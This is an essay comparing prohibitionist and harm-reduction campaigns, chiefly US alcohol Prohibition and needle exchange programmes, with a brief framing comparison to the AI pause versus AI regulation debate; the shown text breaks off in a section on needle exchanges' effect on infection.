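# Bans and harm reduction: how the two camps fared over drugs, gambling, cloning and sex work, and what that says about the AI pause debate

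## The two camps and how to judge their success

People who want to address serious harm from a practice or technology often split into two camps. The abolitionist camp wants the practice ended, or never begun, usually by law. The harm-reduction camp wants it made less dangerous while it continues. Versions of this split have appeared in campaigns over alcohol, illegal drugs, gambling, human cloning and sex work, and a similar one now divides the debate over advanced artificial intelligence. Pause advocates want companies to halt development of the most advanced systems until stated conditions are met, and some also want a lasting ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. Regulatory reformers accept continued development but want binding rules on it, such as testing, audits and incident reports. The older disputes have run for decades,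 long enough to see what each camp won and whether those gains lasted.

In 1988 the two camps clashed in New York over clean needles. By then HIV, spread by shared needles, had infected about half of the city's injecting drug users (Des Jarlais, 2017, *Harm reduction in the USA*). The city's health commissioner, Stephen Joseph, planned to give clean needles to 200 of them. No government agency in the United States had yet done this, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Debra Fraser-Howze, who ran the Black Leadership Commission on AIDS, was appalled. She told a reporter for The Christian Science Monitor's *New York needle program gets mixed reviews* that her side fought hard to teach young people that drug use is immoral, and now "you have the government sanctioning drug use." Yolanda Serrano, who ran a drug prevention and treatment association called ADAPT, replied that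 the plan's opponents offered no alternative. She thought clean needles were at least a step when there were too few treatment programmes.

Heroin was already illegal, and Fraser-Howze wanted the government to stand behind the existing ban. Others opposed needle exchange far more harshly. City Limits, a New York magazine, reports that one Harlem councilman called it a "genocidal campaign". The city's black police chief compared it to the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left black men with syphilis untreated.

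One person could hold both views at different times. Imani Woods, a Brooklyn civil servant, at first thought needle exchange "ineffective, immoral, crazy, ridiculous", according to Pomante's *Women's History Month*, a tribute from a coalition that Woods later helped to found. In 1989 she lost a close friend to HIV. That same year, in Seattle, she watched a man lay out sterile syringes on a table in the open while people came up, swapped their used ones and took leaflets. *Drawing on Black and Queer Communities' Harm Reduction Histories* (Johnson and Sue, 2024) tells the Seattle story from Woods's own later account. She went on to run an exchange herself but did not forget the objection. In the title of an essay on the subject, she compared harm reduction to being told to rearrange the furniture while the house is on fire. Her goal seems to have stayed the same while her belief about what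 would work changed.

### Four terms that people mix up

International Harm Reduction Association's *What is Harm Reduction?* (2013) defines harm reduction as policies and programmes that reduce the harms of drug use among people who are unable or unwilling to stop, and presents it as a complement to efforts to lower drug use overall. The same body, now called Harm Reduction International, has since widened the idea. Its newer *What is Harm Reduction?* includes harms caused by drug laws, such as abusive policing, and lists offering alternatives to approaches that seek to end drug use as one of its goals. The camp's own account has therefore moved some way from working beside the abolitionists towards arguing with them.

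The other three terms describe the state of the law, and they differ in how it treats buyers and sellers.

A prohibition is a law that forbids making, selling or using something. The best-known example is the US national ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933, known as Prohibition. The constitutional amendment banned making, selling and transporting alcohol, but not drinking it.

Decriminalisation removes criminal penalties for an act without necessarily creating a licensed trade. In Portugal since 2001, someone caught with a small amount of a drug for personal use goes before an administrative panel instead of a criminal court, while dealers still face prison. Police can also achieve something similar without a change in the law by no longer applying the penalty.

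Legalisation permits the trade itself, under licences and rules. Canada legalised cannabis in 2018, so both the shop and the customer act lawfully. Drug Science's *Drug Policy Explained* uses the same two countries to illustrate alternatives to prohibition.

Needle exchange, the standard example of harm reduction, can exist under any of these. IAPAC's *What Is Harm Reduction?*, a fact sheet from an association of AIDS care providers, describes US syringe programmes that operate under exemptions to existing law or under local emergency legislation, alongside ordinary policing. A mayor can pay for clean needles and still have dealers arrested. Many harm reductionists also campaign to decriminalise both drugs and sex work, but that is a further demand.

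A law can fall into more than one of these categories. The Nordic model, which Sweden was the first to adopt, in 1999, punishes buying sex but not selling it, so it amounts to prohibition for the buyer and decriminalisation for the seller. The EU's drugs agency, the EMCDDA, acknowledges in *What is decriminalisation of drugs* (2015) that there is no universal agreement on what the terms mean. A politician's promise of decriminalisation is therefore unclear unless it specifies which act it covers and whose penalties would change.

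"Abolitionist" is a worse label because it can name opposite positions. Some abolitionists want to end a practice, as the campaigners against slavery did, while others want to end the laws or institutions that punish people for it. Nineteenth-century campaigners against prostitution first used the word for ending the state's regulation of the trade, but today it usually means ending the trade itself. The American movement to close prisons also calls itself abolitionist, a word it chose to invoke the fight against slavery, as Barkow notes in *Promise or Peril?*, a 2023 law review article. A prison abolitionist and a drug prohibitionist could therefore both claim the label despite their opposing views. From here on, "the abolitionist camp" means the people who want the practice itself ended.

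Barkow's article also helps to explain why the camps fight each other instead of dividing the work. Many prison abolitionists reject what they call "reformist reforms", measures that leave the existing system standing. They oppose money for better prisons or more staff, even where it would improve prisoners' lives, because they expect it to entrench imprisonment. Barkow wants drastic cuts in imprisonment, but she thinks this refusal does too much harm to people now in prison, and she doubts that abolition will ever come. Much of the argument depends on how likely abolition is. A half-measure that makes a practice tolerable may well delay an achievable ban, but if the ban is never going to come, refusing the half-measure lets people suffer for nothing. The same disagreement about odds underlies the quarrel over needles and much of the quarrel over AI.

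### Three tests of success

Campaigners tend to count whatever victories they have, but these are of different kinds. To distinguish them, we can ask whether the camp won a law or a programme, how long the win lasted, and what effect it had on the harm.

Sociologists used to rely heavily on a question like the opening one. In an influential study of American protest groups, William Gamson asked whether a group had gained new advantages, meaning that it had mostly achieved its goals, and whether it had won acceptance. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) explains why later scholars dropped or modified this scheme. It works well enough for a movement with one big demand, such as a ban on alcohol. But a movement can miss its stated goal and still greatly benefit the people it represents, or achieve its goal and change very little. The paper also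 divides lawmaking into stages: getting an issue onto the agenda, writing the bill, passing it, and carrying it out. Protest has the most influence at the first stage, but long-term benefits depend heavily on the last, when the protests have usually ended.

Suppose fireworks injure forty people a year in a small town. A group of parents petitions for a ban, and the council passes one. Residents then drive to the next county to buy fireworks, local shops complain, and the council repeals the ban after two summers. The parents won their ban and kept it for two years, but it did not reduce injuries, which stayed at forty a year.

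In a neighbouring town with the same problem, the parents' petition for a ban fails. But it frightens the shopkeepers, who agree to stop selling the largest shells when local nurses ask them to. Injuries fall to twenty-five and stay there for a decade. The parents got nothing they had asked for, but their petition helped reduce the harm.

New York's needle programme came close to the first town's result. Supporters won it in 1988 over fierce opposition, and the city ended it the next year. In Des Jarlais's account, it got drug users into long-term treatment but was too small to affect unsafe injection or the spread of HIV.

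All three questions are harder to answer than they look. A law that a camp wanted may have passed for reasons unconnected with the camp, and Amenta and colleagues warn that a movement's constituents can gain things the movement did not cause. The repeal date can overstate how long a ban lasted, for example if police stopped enforcing it ten years earlier.

Harm is the hardest of the three to judge. It has to be compared with what would have happened otherwise, and usually the best available comparison is a similar place that did something else. It also has two parts, how much of the practice goes on and how much damage each instance does, which can move in opposite directions. A ban might reduce the number of drinkers but make the remaining drink more poisonous. A needle exchange might reduce infections without changing how much people inject. Serrano would see that second result as the whole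 point, but someone who holds that drug use is wrong in itself would have no reason to be satisfied with it. The two parts therefore need separate figures, because a single verdict on harm would implicitly favor one camp.

### Radical flanks and unlikely allies

The parents in the second town helped the nurses. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, meaning the help or harm that a movement's extreme wing does to its moderate wing. Haines, who first studied the effect systematically in the American civil rights and Black Power movements, adds in *Radical Flank Effects* that outside audiences decide who counts as radical, according to how legitimate they find each group's aims, rhetoric and tactics. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, describe how the effect can go either way. People may find the moderates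 reasonable by contrast with the radicals, or they may lump the two together and hold the moderates guilty by association. The paper's own experiments, on animal rights and climate groups, found the contrast effect. Chenoweth and Schock (2015), in *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, separate radical methods from radical goals, and both from an uncompromising stance. People who call for a total ban have a radical goal, but their methods may be as moderate as writing to their legislators, so evidence about riots or sabotage does not automatically apply to them.

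Another pattern is that bans can draw support from people who profit from them as well as from moral campaigners. The economist Bruce Yandle spent part of the 1970s reviewing proposed federal regulations in Washington, and was surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared losing them. Yandle (1983), in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, explained this with the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell illegal drink, like them because they shut down the legal competition for a day. The two groups form a coalition in the sense that they support the same rule, often without ever meeting. Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle made the stronger claim that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it, one supplying the moral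 case and the other the money. He also pointed out that the bootleggers care about the details, since they would back a limit on Sunday sales but never one on Sunday drinking. If Yandle is right, a ban that rests on moral feeling alone should be short-lived, which can be checked against the historical cases. But the theory is too easy to apply. Yandle himself wrote that once you know it, bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere", and nearly every law makes somebody richer. Showing that a real coalition existed requires evidence that the people who profited from a law also pushed for it.

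### Few cases and a borrowed term

The five disputes covered here, over alcohol, drugs, gambling, cloning and sex work, were chosen because they are famous, which makes them a poor sample. People remember bans that collapse in public and tend to forget bans that work, along with the things they banned. Few people now could describe the 1906 treaty against matches made with white phosphorus, a chemical that rotted match workers' jaws. A list of well-known bans may therefore make bans look weaker than they are. Chenoweth and Schock make a related complaint about research on radical flanks, much of which examines a single movement, often an American one, and some of which mistakes funding and attention for lasting results. Five cases can suggest how a ban fails or a programme survives, and they can refute a claim that bans never last, but they can't establish a success rate.

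The other difficulty is that the term "harm reduction" only partly fits AI rules. Most people who want such rules do not call themselves harm reductionists. They resemble harm reductionists in accepting that the activity will continue and trying to lower the damage, but otherwise the analogy fits badly. Johnson and Sue describe harm reduction as growing up as mutual aid by and for people who use drugs, and its practitioners try to avoid coercion. AI rules are coercive by design, and they bind companies, whose products may harm people who never chose to use them. A drug user who accepts a clean needle protects himself first, whereas an AI company that pays for an outside audit is mostly protecting other people, so it has less reason to want one.

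The question about harm also changes for AI. Health officials could count HIV infections before and after a needle exchange opened. The disaster that pause advocates fear most, losing control of a system more capable than its makers, has not happened, so there is no earlier count to compare with what happens after a law passes.

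## Alcohol: the ban that won a constitutional amendment and lost it

American campaigners against drink spent most of the nineteenth century trying milder methods, such as mutual support, medical treatment and sober entertainment. By about 1900 most of the movement had decided that only the law would work. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, which reprints a 2006 essay by the historian Jack Blocker, describes a stalemate at that point, when only a handful of states banned the sale of alcohol and some of those hardly enforced the ban. Within twenty years the campaigners had won a constitutional amendment imposing a national ban, but the country repealed it less than fourteen years after the ban took effect.

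### How the Anti-Saloon League won

The Anti-Saloon League, which the minister Howard Hyde Russell founded in Oberlin, Ohio, in 1893, broke the stalemate. It organised through Protestant churches and, according to Ohio State University's *Anti-Saloon League*, worked only on prohibition. It cared about how politicians voted, and did not even ask its own members to promise not to drink.

The Anti-Saloon League had simple rules for elections, according to the Westerville History Museum's *Anti-Saloon League Is Formed*. If both candidates were dry, the League stayed out of the race. If only one was dry, it worked to defeat the "wet" one, whatever his party. If both were wet, it tried to find a dry candidate to run in a primary.

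This gave a minority a lot of power. Suppose a district has 480 loyal Republicans, 480 loyal Democrats and 40 people who vote only on alcohol. Those 40 decide the election, and they will switch parties next time if they have to. Even a candidate who enjoyed whisky could see that voting dry was the safe choice.

The League also took on easier campaigns first, beginning with local option, a vote in which a town or county decides whether to allow the sale of alcohol. Illinois passed a local option law in 1907, and by 1910 voters had made 40 of its 102 counties dry, according to Citizendium's *Anti-Saloon League*. Six whole states went dry between 1907 and 1909. The liquor industry fought back, and by 1912 progress had slowed.

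In 1913, just as the state campaigns were stalling, the League announced a campaign for a constitutional amendment. Blocker gives some good reasons for this. A national ban had always been the goal, and the League had to look militant to hold off rivals within the movement. An amendment also needed two-thirds of Congress and three-quarters of the state legislatures but no popular vote, and the League knew how to frighten legislators.

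Several conditions helped the prohibitionists. Alcohol consumption per head had risen by nearly a third between 1900 and 1913, so they had a real health problem to point to. The alliance between brewers and distillers fell apart. The federal government was also becoming less dependent on alcohol taxes. In 1914 it collected about 35% of its revenue from brewing and distilling, according to *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020). But in 1913 the states had ratified an amendment allowing a federal income tax, and when that tax grew during the First World War, the Treasury could afford to lose the revenue from alcohol.

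The war also stirred up feeling against German-American brewers and discredited the German-American Alliance, a leading opponent of the ban. Westerville History Museum's *History of the Movement* presents anti-German sentiment as a tool that led to the amendment's passage, whereas Blocker thinks the war played a minor role. The dates favour Blocker's view. As American Heritage points out, voters elected the Congress that proposed the amendment in 1916, before the United States entered the war. The decisive ratification votes came after the fighting stopped, with the thirty-sixth state ratifying in January 1919. In the end, 46 of the 48 states ratified.

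Up to that point, many people could vote to close the saloons and still drink at home, because most state laws targeted saloons and left private drinking alone. *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis* (Dills and Miron, 2003) notes, for example, that Alabama was officially dry but let each citizen import two quarts of spirits, two gallons of wine or five gallons of beer every fifteen days.

### The Volstead Act and the 0.5% limit

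The Eighteenth Amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" but did not define them. Congress defined them in the Volstead Act, passed in October 1919, after the states had ratified the amendment. Wayne Wheeler, the League's legislative chief, played a large part in drafting both texts, according to Westerville History Museum's *Leaders of the Anti-Saloon League*. The act treated any drink with 0.5% alcohol or more as intoxicating. Ordinary beer is several times stronger, and wine is stronger still.

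Brewers, who had expected to go on selling beer of moderate strength, were stunned, as were many voters who had thought the ban was aimed at other people. The act let people keep alcohol at home for themselves and their guests, and it allowed wine for religious use and liquor on prescription. Grape growers could also legally sell concentrate, which buyers mixed with water and fermented. But the legal trade disappeared. The country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer in 1916 and none ten years later.

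Throughout the 1920s, opponents proposed allowing beer and light wine, and the League refused. According to Blocker, its leaders expected drinkers with fixed habits to die off gradually while a new generation grew up without alcohol, and legal beer would have undermined that plan. They also believed decades of experience had shown that half-measures were useless, much as the prison abolitionists in Barkow's article distrust reforms that make prisons more tolerable.

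The League's leaders argued over whether to concentrate on enforcement, as Wheeler wanted, or on educating the public, as the editor Ernest Cherrington preferred. The dominant wing insisted on zero tolerance, which put the League on the same side as the Ku Klux Klan and other intolerant groups and helped convince young people that Prohibition was stuffy and oppressive.

The League never secured the means to enforce such a strict law. The amendment gave the federal government and the states "concurrent power" to enforce it, and the League expected state police and courts to do most of the enforcement. It did not press for a large federal force, partly to avoid a quarrel with Southern officials who guarded their states' rights. But a state could stop enforcing the ban by repealing its own law, as New York did in 1923, and the federal government could not make up for the lost enforcement.

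Blocker thinks a looser ban, such as one that allowed beer, might have survived in 1933 while still controlling the most dangerous kinds of drinking. *What Are the Policy Lessons of National Alcohol Prohibition* gives the general idea some support. It concludes from later experience that partial bans can bring large health benefits with an acceptable level of social harm. But voters kept supporting the strict ban for most of a decade, so its strictness can't fully explain its repeal.

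### Repeal

The organised opposition had two main groups. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment drew on conservative businessmen who disliked the growth of federal power. Pauline Sabin, a wealthy New York Republican who had once favoured the ban, founded the larger Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform in 1929, and it grew to hundreds of thousands of members. They argued that Prohibition had bred lawlessness and put their children at risk. Their opposition made it much harder for temperance campaigners to sustain their long-standing claim to speak for women and the home.

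These arguments had little effect on voters at first. In 1928 Herbert Hoover, who defended Prohibition, beat Al Smith, who opposed it. By then, Americans had seen years of bootlegging, crowded courts and speakeasies, the illegal bars that replaced saloons. If disgust with these had been enough to end the ban, it should have shown up in that election.

The Depression strengthened the case for repeal. Governments were desperate for money, which a liquor tax could raise, and breweries would hire people. Prohibitionists had spent years telling voters that the ban brought prosperity, so the slump undermined their argument. The very rich also had an interest in repeal, since liquor taxes would ease the pressure to raise taxes on incomes and inheritances, and Jacks and colleagues describe some of them as among the most generous donors to the cause. This is an example of Yandle's bootleggers and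 Baptists in which the people who stood to gain did push for the change, in this case to end a ban. State governments later turned back to gambling for similar reasons.

Franklin Roosevelt, who supported repeal, won in 1932, and in March 1933 he signed a law allowing weak beer and wine. Congress, meanwhile, sent the Twenty-first Amendment to specially elected state conventions instead of to the legislatures. The League's method relied on legislators' fear of a small bloc of voters, but convention delegates voted only on repeal and had no seats to defend. Voters chose delegates pledged to one side. By December 5, 1933, enough states had ratified the amendment to end Prohibition.

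Blocker concludes that the repeal groups channelled public feeling but did not create it, and that the economic collapse ended a ban that might otherwise have continued. The 1928 presidential election is strong evidence for this, although it is a crude test of opinion on one law. Schrad (2007) adds that neither the schemes of individual leaders nor gradual cultural change can explain why the country adopted the ban so quickly and turned against it just as quickly.

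### State stores, licences and dry counties

John D. Rockefeller Jr., a teetotaller whose family had given the League large sums, turned against Prohibition in 1932 and paid for a study of what should replace it. The lawyer Raymond Fosdick and the engineer Albert Scott published the results in 1933 as *Toward Liquor Control*. They thought the main danger was private profit, because a seller who earns more by selling more will encourage people to drink. They preferred a state monopoly that would sell spirits and the stronger wines and beers in plain shops for people to take home. For states that would not accept this, they described a strict licensing system. They wanted weak beer to be easy to buy, hoping people would choose it over spirits.

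More than a dozen states, including Pennsylvania, set up monopolies, and most of the others licensed private sellers. Fosdick and Scott accepted that people would drink and tried to design a trade that would do less damage, though they did not use the phrase "harm reduction". Their broad approach has lasted far longer than Prohibition, but Blocker notes that federal alcohol policy after repeal dealt with economic matters and dropped public health. Licensing boards favoured shops over bars, which helped make the home the main place where Americans drink.

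Some states and counties stayed dry after national Prohibition ended in 1933. The Twenty-first Amendment forbade people to bring alcohol into a state against that state's laws, and many states again let localities decide whether to allow sales. By 1935, 2,120 counties allowed at least some sales, but 991 were still dry. The last dry state repealed its prohibition law in 1966.

The result was patchy, as the twin cities of Texarkana show. On the Arkansas side, a 1935 state law made every county wet unless its voters chose otherwise, and the city went wet immediately. On the Texas side, the city went back to the ban its county had adopted in 1911, and shops could not sell beer and wine to take home until 2011. The local bans that the League had started with and that voters had chosen outlasted the national one by decades.

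### What the ban did to drinking

It is not obvious how to judge whether Prohibition succeeded. Blocker treats it as a public health measure and judges it by drinking and disease. Levine and Reinarman, in *From Prohibition to Regulation*, object that the prohibitionists were "utopian moralists" who expected the end of legal drink to solve the country's main social problems. The evangelist Billy Sunday, in a sermon they quote, promised to "turn our prisons into factories". By that standard the ban failed completely. Health is a fairer test of whether such a law can do any good, and researchers have been able to measure it.

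Nobody knows how much Americans drank between 1920 and 1933, because a banned trade leaves no sales or tax records, so researchers have to infer it from the effects of drinking. In *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), Miron and Zwiebel used statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime to estimate that consumption fell at first to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then climbed over the next several years to about 60–70%. They also estimated that consumption was virtually the same just after repeal as in the last years of the ban.

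Each of these indicators can mislead. Arrests for drunkenness depend on how strictly the police enforce the law, and under a ban they may be stricter or more corrupt. Deaths from alcoholism can rise because liquor has become more toxic, even if people are drinking less. Cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver that heavy drinking often causes, may take years to kill, and deaths from it are a poor measure of light drinking.

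Blocker uses sales figures, which resume in 1934, to support a more favourable view of Prohibition. Just after repeal, consumption was 1.2 gallons of pure alcohol per person of drinking age, less than half the earlier peak of 2.6. Consumption did not pass that peak until the early 1970s. In 1939, 42% of Americans told pollsters they never drank. Blocker infers that a generation learned to drink less or not at all because of Prohibition.

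Poverty may explain some of the low drinking in 1934. Jacks and colleagues point out that cigarette consumption, which no law restricted, fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1933. The 1934 figures must also miss whatever people were still buying from bootleggers. But drinking stayed below its old peak through the prosperous 1950s and 1960s, which poverty can't explain. This makes Blocker's inference plausible, though other changes in American life could have had the same effect.

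### Cirrhosis and the choice of baseline

Many writers have reported that cirrhosis deaths fell by almost half, typically by comparing a year such as 1915 with one such as 1925. Dills and Miron found that the rate started to fall in 1908, dropped quickly from about 1916, and had nearly reached its low by 1919, before national Prohibition began. Some of the steepest falls were in states that had not banned alcohol themselves, such as New York and Pennsylvania.

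To separate the ban's effect from this earlier decline, they built a statistical model of the death rate in each state and year. The model included the previous year's rate, whether the state had its own ban, whether national Prohibition was in force, liquor taxes, average income and the age of the population. It also included the British cirrhosis rate, as a rough measure of changing attitudes to drink across countries.

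The previous year's rate had a large effect, with a coefficient of about 0.87. If something pushes cirrhosis below its usual level, about half of the drop remains five years later. A low rate in 1919 would therefore have kept the rate low for much of the 1920s even without a ban. Dills and Miron simulated the years after 1920 without Prohibition and found that the actual death rate was 12.6% lower than the simulated rate, on average across versions of their model. They summarize this as a reduction of 10–20%. However, the results varied widely between versions, and some implied that Prohibition increased cirrhosis.

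The ban's effect on health depends partly on whether it includes the restrictions Congress imposed before 1920, such as stopping the distilling of spirits in 1917 and closing the breweries in 1918. If these measures caused the fall in cirrhosis, the dry movement reduced the disease by more than 10–20%. Dills and Miron doubt it, because the decline began much earlier and Congress provided no money for enforcement. They suggest other causes, including the fall in immigration and the 1918 influenza, which may have killed people who would otherwise have died of cirrhosis, but they say they cannot rule out the policies as a cause.

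If alcohol became several times more expensive under Prohibition, as is usually thought, heavy drinking should have fallen much further than the cirrhosis figures imply. Perhaps heavy drinkers hardly respond to price, or perhaps prices rose less than people think. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, suggests that bootleggers could sell fairly cheaply because they paid no taxes and followed no regulations.

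The evidence on the earlier state bans conflicts as well. Dills and Miron found that the bans had almost no effect on cirrhosis. *Did Early Twentieth-Century Alcohol Prohibition Affect Mortality?* (Law and Marks, 2020) found that they significantly reduced deaths. Law and Marks counted more kinds of alcohol-related deaths, including those from poor decisions as well as disease. They also dated each ban from when it was enforced, which was often a year or more after it passed, and allowed for counties that were already dry. Their design seems better, but it depends on knowing which counties were dry. Jacks and colleagues checked the standard dataset for a few states and found that about three-quarters of the entries they examined were wrong. Ohio, for instance, appeared as entirely dry after an 1883 vote that the courts had thrown out.

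### Poisoned liquor and infant deaths

The alcohol that people still drank became more dangerous under Prohibition. Beer consumption collapsed, while spirits regained some of the ground they had lost to beer over the previous 75 years. Much of the supply was industrial alcohol that bootleggers had redistilled. To stop this, the government in the mid-1920s ordered manufacturers to add much more methanol, a poison that is almost impossible to remove. Estimates of the resulting deaths range from 1,600 to 11,700 a year. People who wanted to stop drinking also had less help, because the asylums and self-help societies that had once treated them were gone and Alcoholics Anonymous did not begin until 1935.

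Jacks and colleagues measured some of this by studying the end of the ban. Places went wet at different times after 1933, so the researchers could compare the change in deaths where alcohol became legal with the change where it did not. They studied 946 cities from 1933 to 1936, stopping there because new antibacterial drugs sharply cut deaths from 1937. After a city went wet, deaths from accidents not involving cars fell by 11.6%, which amounts to about 3,277 fewer deaths a year. Poisoned liquor is the likely explanation, but it is unproven because the category includes drownings and lightning strikes as well as poisonings. They found no clear effect on murder in these cities, although a smaller sample of larger cities showed a drop of roughly 15% for two or three years.

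*Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021), a companion study of counties from 1933 to 1939, found that after repeal infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that went wet and by 4.7% in neighboring dry counties, where people could presumably cross the line to buy alcohol. It put the total at 26,960 deaths, but that figure is uncertain, as a 2017 draft of the same study put it at 13,665. The likely cause is drinking during pregnancy, which few people then knew to be harmful, but no records exist of how much mothers drank.

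On the later figures, repeal caused about 4,493 infant deaths a year and prevented about 3,277 other deaths, and Jacks and colleagues conclude that it probably harmed public health overall in the short run. The comparison is uncertain because the infant deaths cover the whole country, while the accidental deaths cover only cities of more than 10,000 people, so any lives that safer liquor saved in small towns and on farms are missing. However, the fall in accidental deaths seems to have faded within about four years, while some of the damage from drinking in pregnancy appeared much later. Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues (2023), in *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition*, found that people born in wet states in the 1930s had 3.3% higher mortality between 1990 and 2004.

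## Needle exchange: a harm-reduction service that spread against official hostility

Supporters of needle exchange often had a small service running before most politicians approved of it, whereas the Anti-Saloon League won its law first and then failed to secure the means to enforce it. In the United States, supporters kept needle exchanges going for more than twenty years while the federal government mostly refused to fund them. Nearly half the world's countries now have at least one programme, although many of these are small and depend on foreign money.

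### How a shared needle spreads infection

People who inject into a vein often draw a little blood back into the syringe to check that the needle is in place. Some of that blood stays behind, and the next person to use the syringe injects it along with the drug. HIV and hepatitis C both spread this way. Hepatitis C also spreads through other equipment, such as drug-preparation containers, filters and rinse water, according to *Needle syringe programmes and opioid substitution therapy for preventing hepatitis C transmission* (Platt, Minozzi and colleagues, 2017), a review for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence.

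A needle and syringe programme hands out sterile equipment and usually takes back used equipment, so each contaminated needle stays in use for less time. If one injector in five carried a virus and each needle passed through ten people, on average more than half of all injections would be with a needle that an infected person had already used. If an exchange cut the number of users per needle to two, that share would fall to one in ten, even if people injected just as often.

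Researchers in New Haven, Connecticut, looked for this effect in the syringes that people returned. Des Jarlais reports that the proportion containing HIV antibodies fell over time, which suggested that people were sharing less. The researchers put the figures into a mathematical model and concluded that the exchange had probably reduced new infections.

### Amsterdam and Britain

The first exchange was a response to hepatitis B, another virus that spreads through shared needles. In the early 1980s, a large pharmacy in central Amsterdam stopped selling syringes to drug users. A drug users' union, the Junkiebond, began handing out clean ones with help from the city's health service. When HIV testing began a year later, more than 30% of the injecting drug users tested had the virus. The health department quickly expanded the exchange, and other Dutch cities set up their own.

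In Britain, early tests found a lot of HIV among injectors in Edinburgh, less in London and little elsewhere, which meant much of the country still had time to prevent an epidemic. The health department sent a delegation to New York to see what a severe epidemic looked like. It then set up pilot exchanges in several cities, evaluated them quickly and expanded them. The pilots showed that an exchange had to be "user friendly" or people would not come.

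Margaret Thatcher's Conservative government, which ran the pilots, had no sympathy for drug use. But in 1988 its Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs judged HIV a greater danger to individual and public health than drug misuse, a view ministers could accept while still condemning drugs.

### The American funding ban

New York's health department proposed a pilot in 1985, three years before Stephen Joseph opened one. Someone leaked the commissioner's memo to the police, who effectively vetoed the plan. Crack cocaine and the violent trade in it made politicians even more afraid of appearing to condone drugs.

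In 1988, Congress banned the use of federal money to give people needles for injecting illegal drugs. Senator Jesse Helms of North Carolina led the effort. The law allowed the ban to end if the Surgeon General determined that exchanges would be effective in reducing both drug abuse and the risk of HIV (Weinmeyer 2016, *Needle Exchange Programs' Status in US Politics*). But the federal government, the main funder of research on preventing HIV, refused to pay for studies of needle exchange. Des Jarlais calls this a catch-22. Private foundations paid for some of the early research instead, including the New Haven study.

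The ban did not forbid exchanges, so states, cities and charities could still pay for them. A national network grew from about 50 programmes in 1995 to more than 100 in 1997. By then a panel of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, had concluded that exchanges reduced HIV without increasing drug use, and had recommended ending the ban.

In 1997 Congress changed the test for lifting the ban on federal funding. The health secretary, Donna Shalala, now had to find that exchanges prevented HIV and did not encourage drug use, which was easier than showing that they reduced drug use. She made that finding in April 1998 and had prepared a press conference to announce the end of the ban. Republicans in Congress attacked the plan. According to Fisher's *A History of The Ban on Federal Funding for Syringe Exchange Programs*, the administration's own drug policy director,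 General Barry McCaffrey, attacked it too. President Clinton backed down, and Shalala announced that the ban would stay.

Barack Obama promised as a candidate to lift the ban, but his first budget request kept it. Democrats in Congress removed it in 2009. In February 2011, the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, formally determined that exchanges would reduce both drug abuse and HIV, as the original law had required. Drug Policy Facts' *Harm Reduction Service Programs / Syringe Service Programs / Needle Exchange Programs* lists her notice. The ban returned that December. Republicans, who had won the House of Representatives, asked for it in budget negotiations, and Obama and the Senate Democrats accepted it to avoid delaying the federal budget.

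In 2015, 181 people caught HIV in Scott County, Indiana, a rural county of 23,744. Most had shared needles to inject a prescription painkiller. Indiana law prohibited needle exchange, and Governor Mike Pence had opposed it, but in March he declared an emergency and called for temporary exchanges. In December, Congress voted to let federal money pay for staff, rent, vehicles and almost everything else an exchange needs. Republicans Hal Rogers and Mitch McConnell of Kentucky and Shelley Moore Capito of West Virginia led the change.

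Congress added no new money, and programmes still could not use federal funds to buy the needles themselves. Needles are cheap, so the restriction costs the programmes little, but it has been hard to remove. Roll Call reports that Democrats failed again to remove it during negotiations over the 2022 budget.

### Why the ban lasted

Weinmeyer considers the opposition "purely ideological" and traces it to the belief that clean needles would undercut the message that drug use is wrong. Showalter (2018), in *Federal funding for syringe exchange in the US*, argues that this clash between conservative morality and science mattered less than who had AIDS, where they lived and how American government divides power. He studied how the ban survived and ended, using news coverage, archives and interviews.

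If evidence alone had decided the matter, the ban would have ended in 1998 and would not have returned ten months after Sebelius's finding. But Des Jarlais credits research with persuading state and local governments to pay for exchanges.

Moral conviction explains much of what politicians said, and probably why Congress still refused to buy needles in 2015, but it does not explain the timing. Republicans controlled both houses of the Congress that voted for the partial repeal, and there is no sign that they had come to approve of injecting drugs. Thatcher's government had not needed to change its views either.

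Showalter's account fits 2015 better. In the 1980s, AIDS among people who injected drugs was concentrated in Northeastern cities, far from most Congress members' voters. By 2015, opioid addiction had spread through suburbs and rural areas, including in Kentucky and West Virginia. The Scientific American journalist Steve Mirsky, citing a BuzzFeed report, also links the Republican votes to the Indiana outbreak and to Kentucky's decision that year to set up its own programme.

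Federalism may also help explain why the ban lasted so long. Members of Congress from places with little AIDS could block federal money for everyone, while the worst-hit states and cities could pay for exchanges themselves, which probably eased some of the pressure on Congress. In Britain, by contrast, the health department could move from pilots to a national service without having to win over a hostile legislature.

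Showalter's explanation works less well for 2009 and 2011. The geography of the epidemic cannot have changed much between those years, but control of the House changed. His six interviewees were all Californian researchers and activists, who had little first-hand knowledge of why Republicans changed their votes. A reasonable reading is that party control decided whether each year's budget kept the ban, and that the spread of opioids made Republicans willing to loosen it.

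### What exchanges do to infection

Randomised trials of the effect on infection are scarce, and Nora Volkow, who headed the National Institute on Drug Abuse, said in 2004 that they were not feasible. Researchers therefore mostly compare people who use an exchange often with people who use it rarely or never. These groups may differ in other ways that can badly distort the results.

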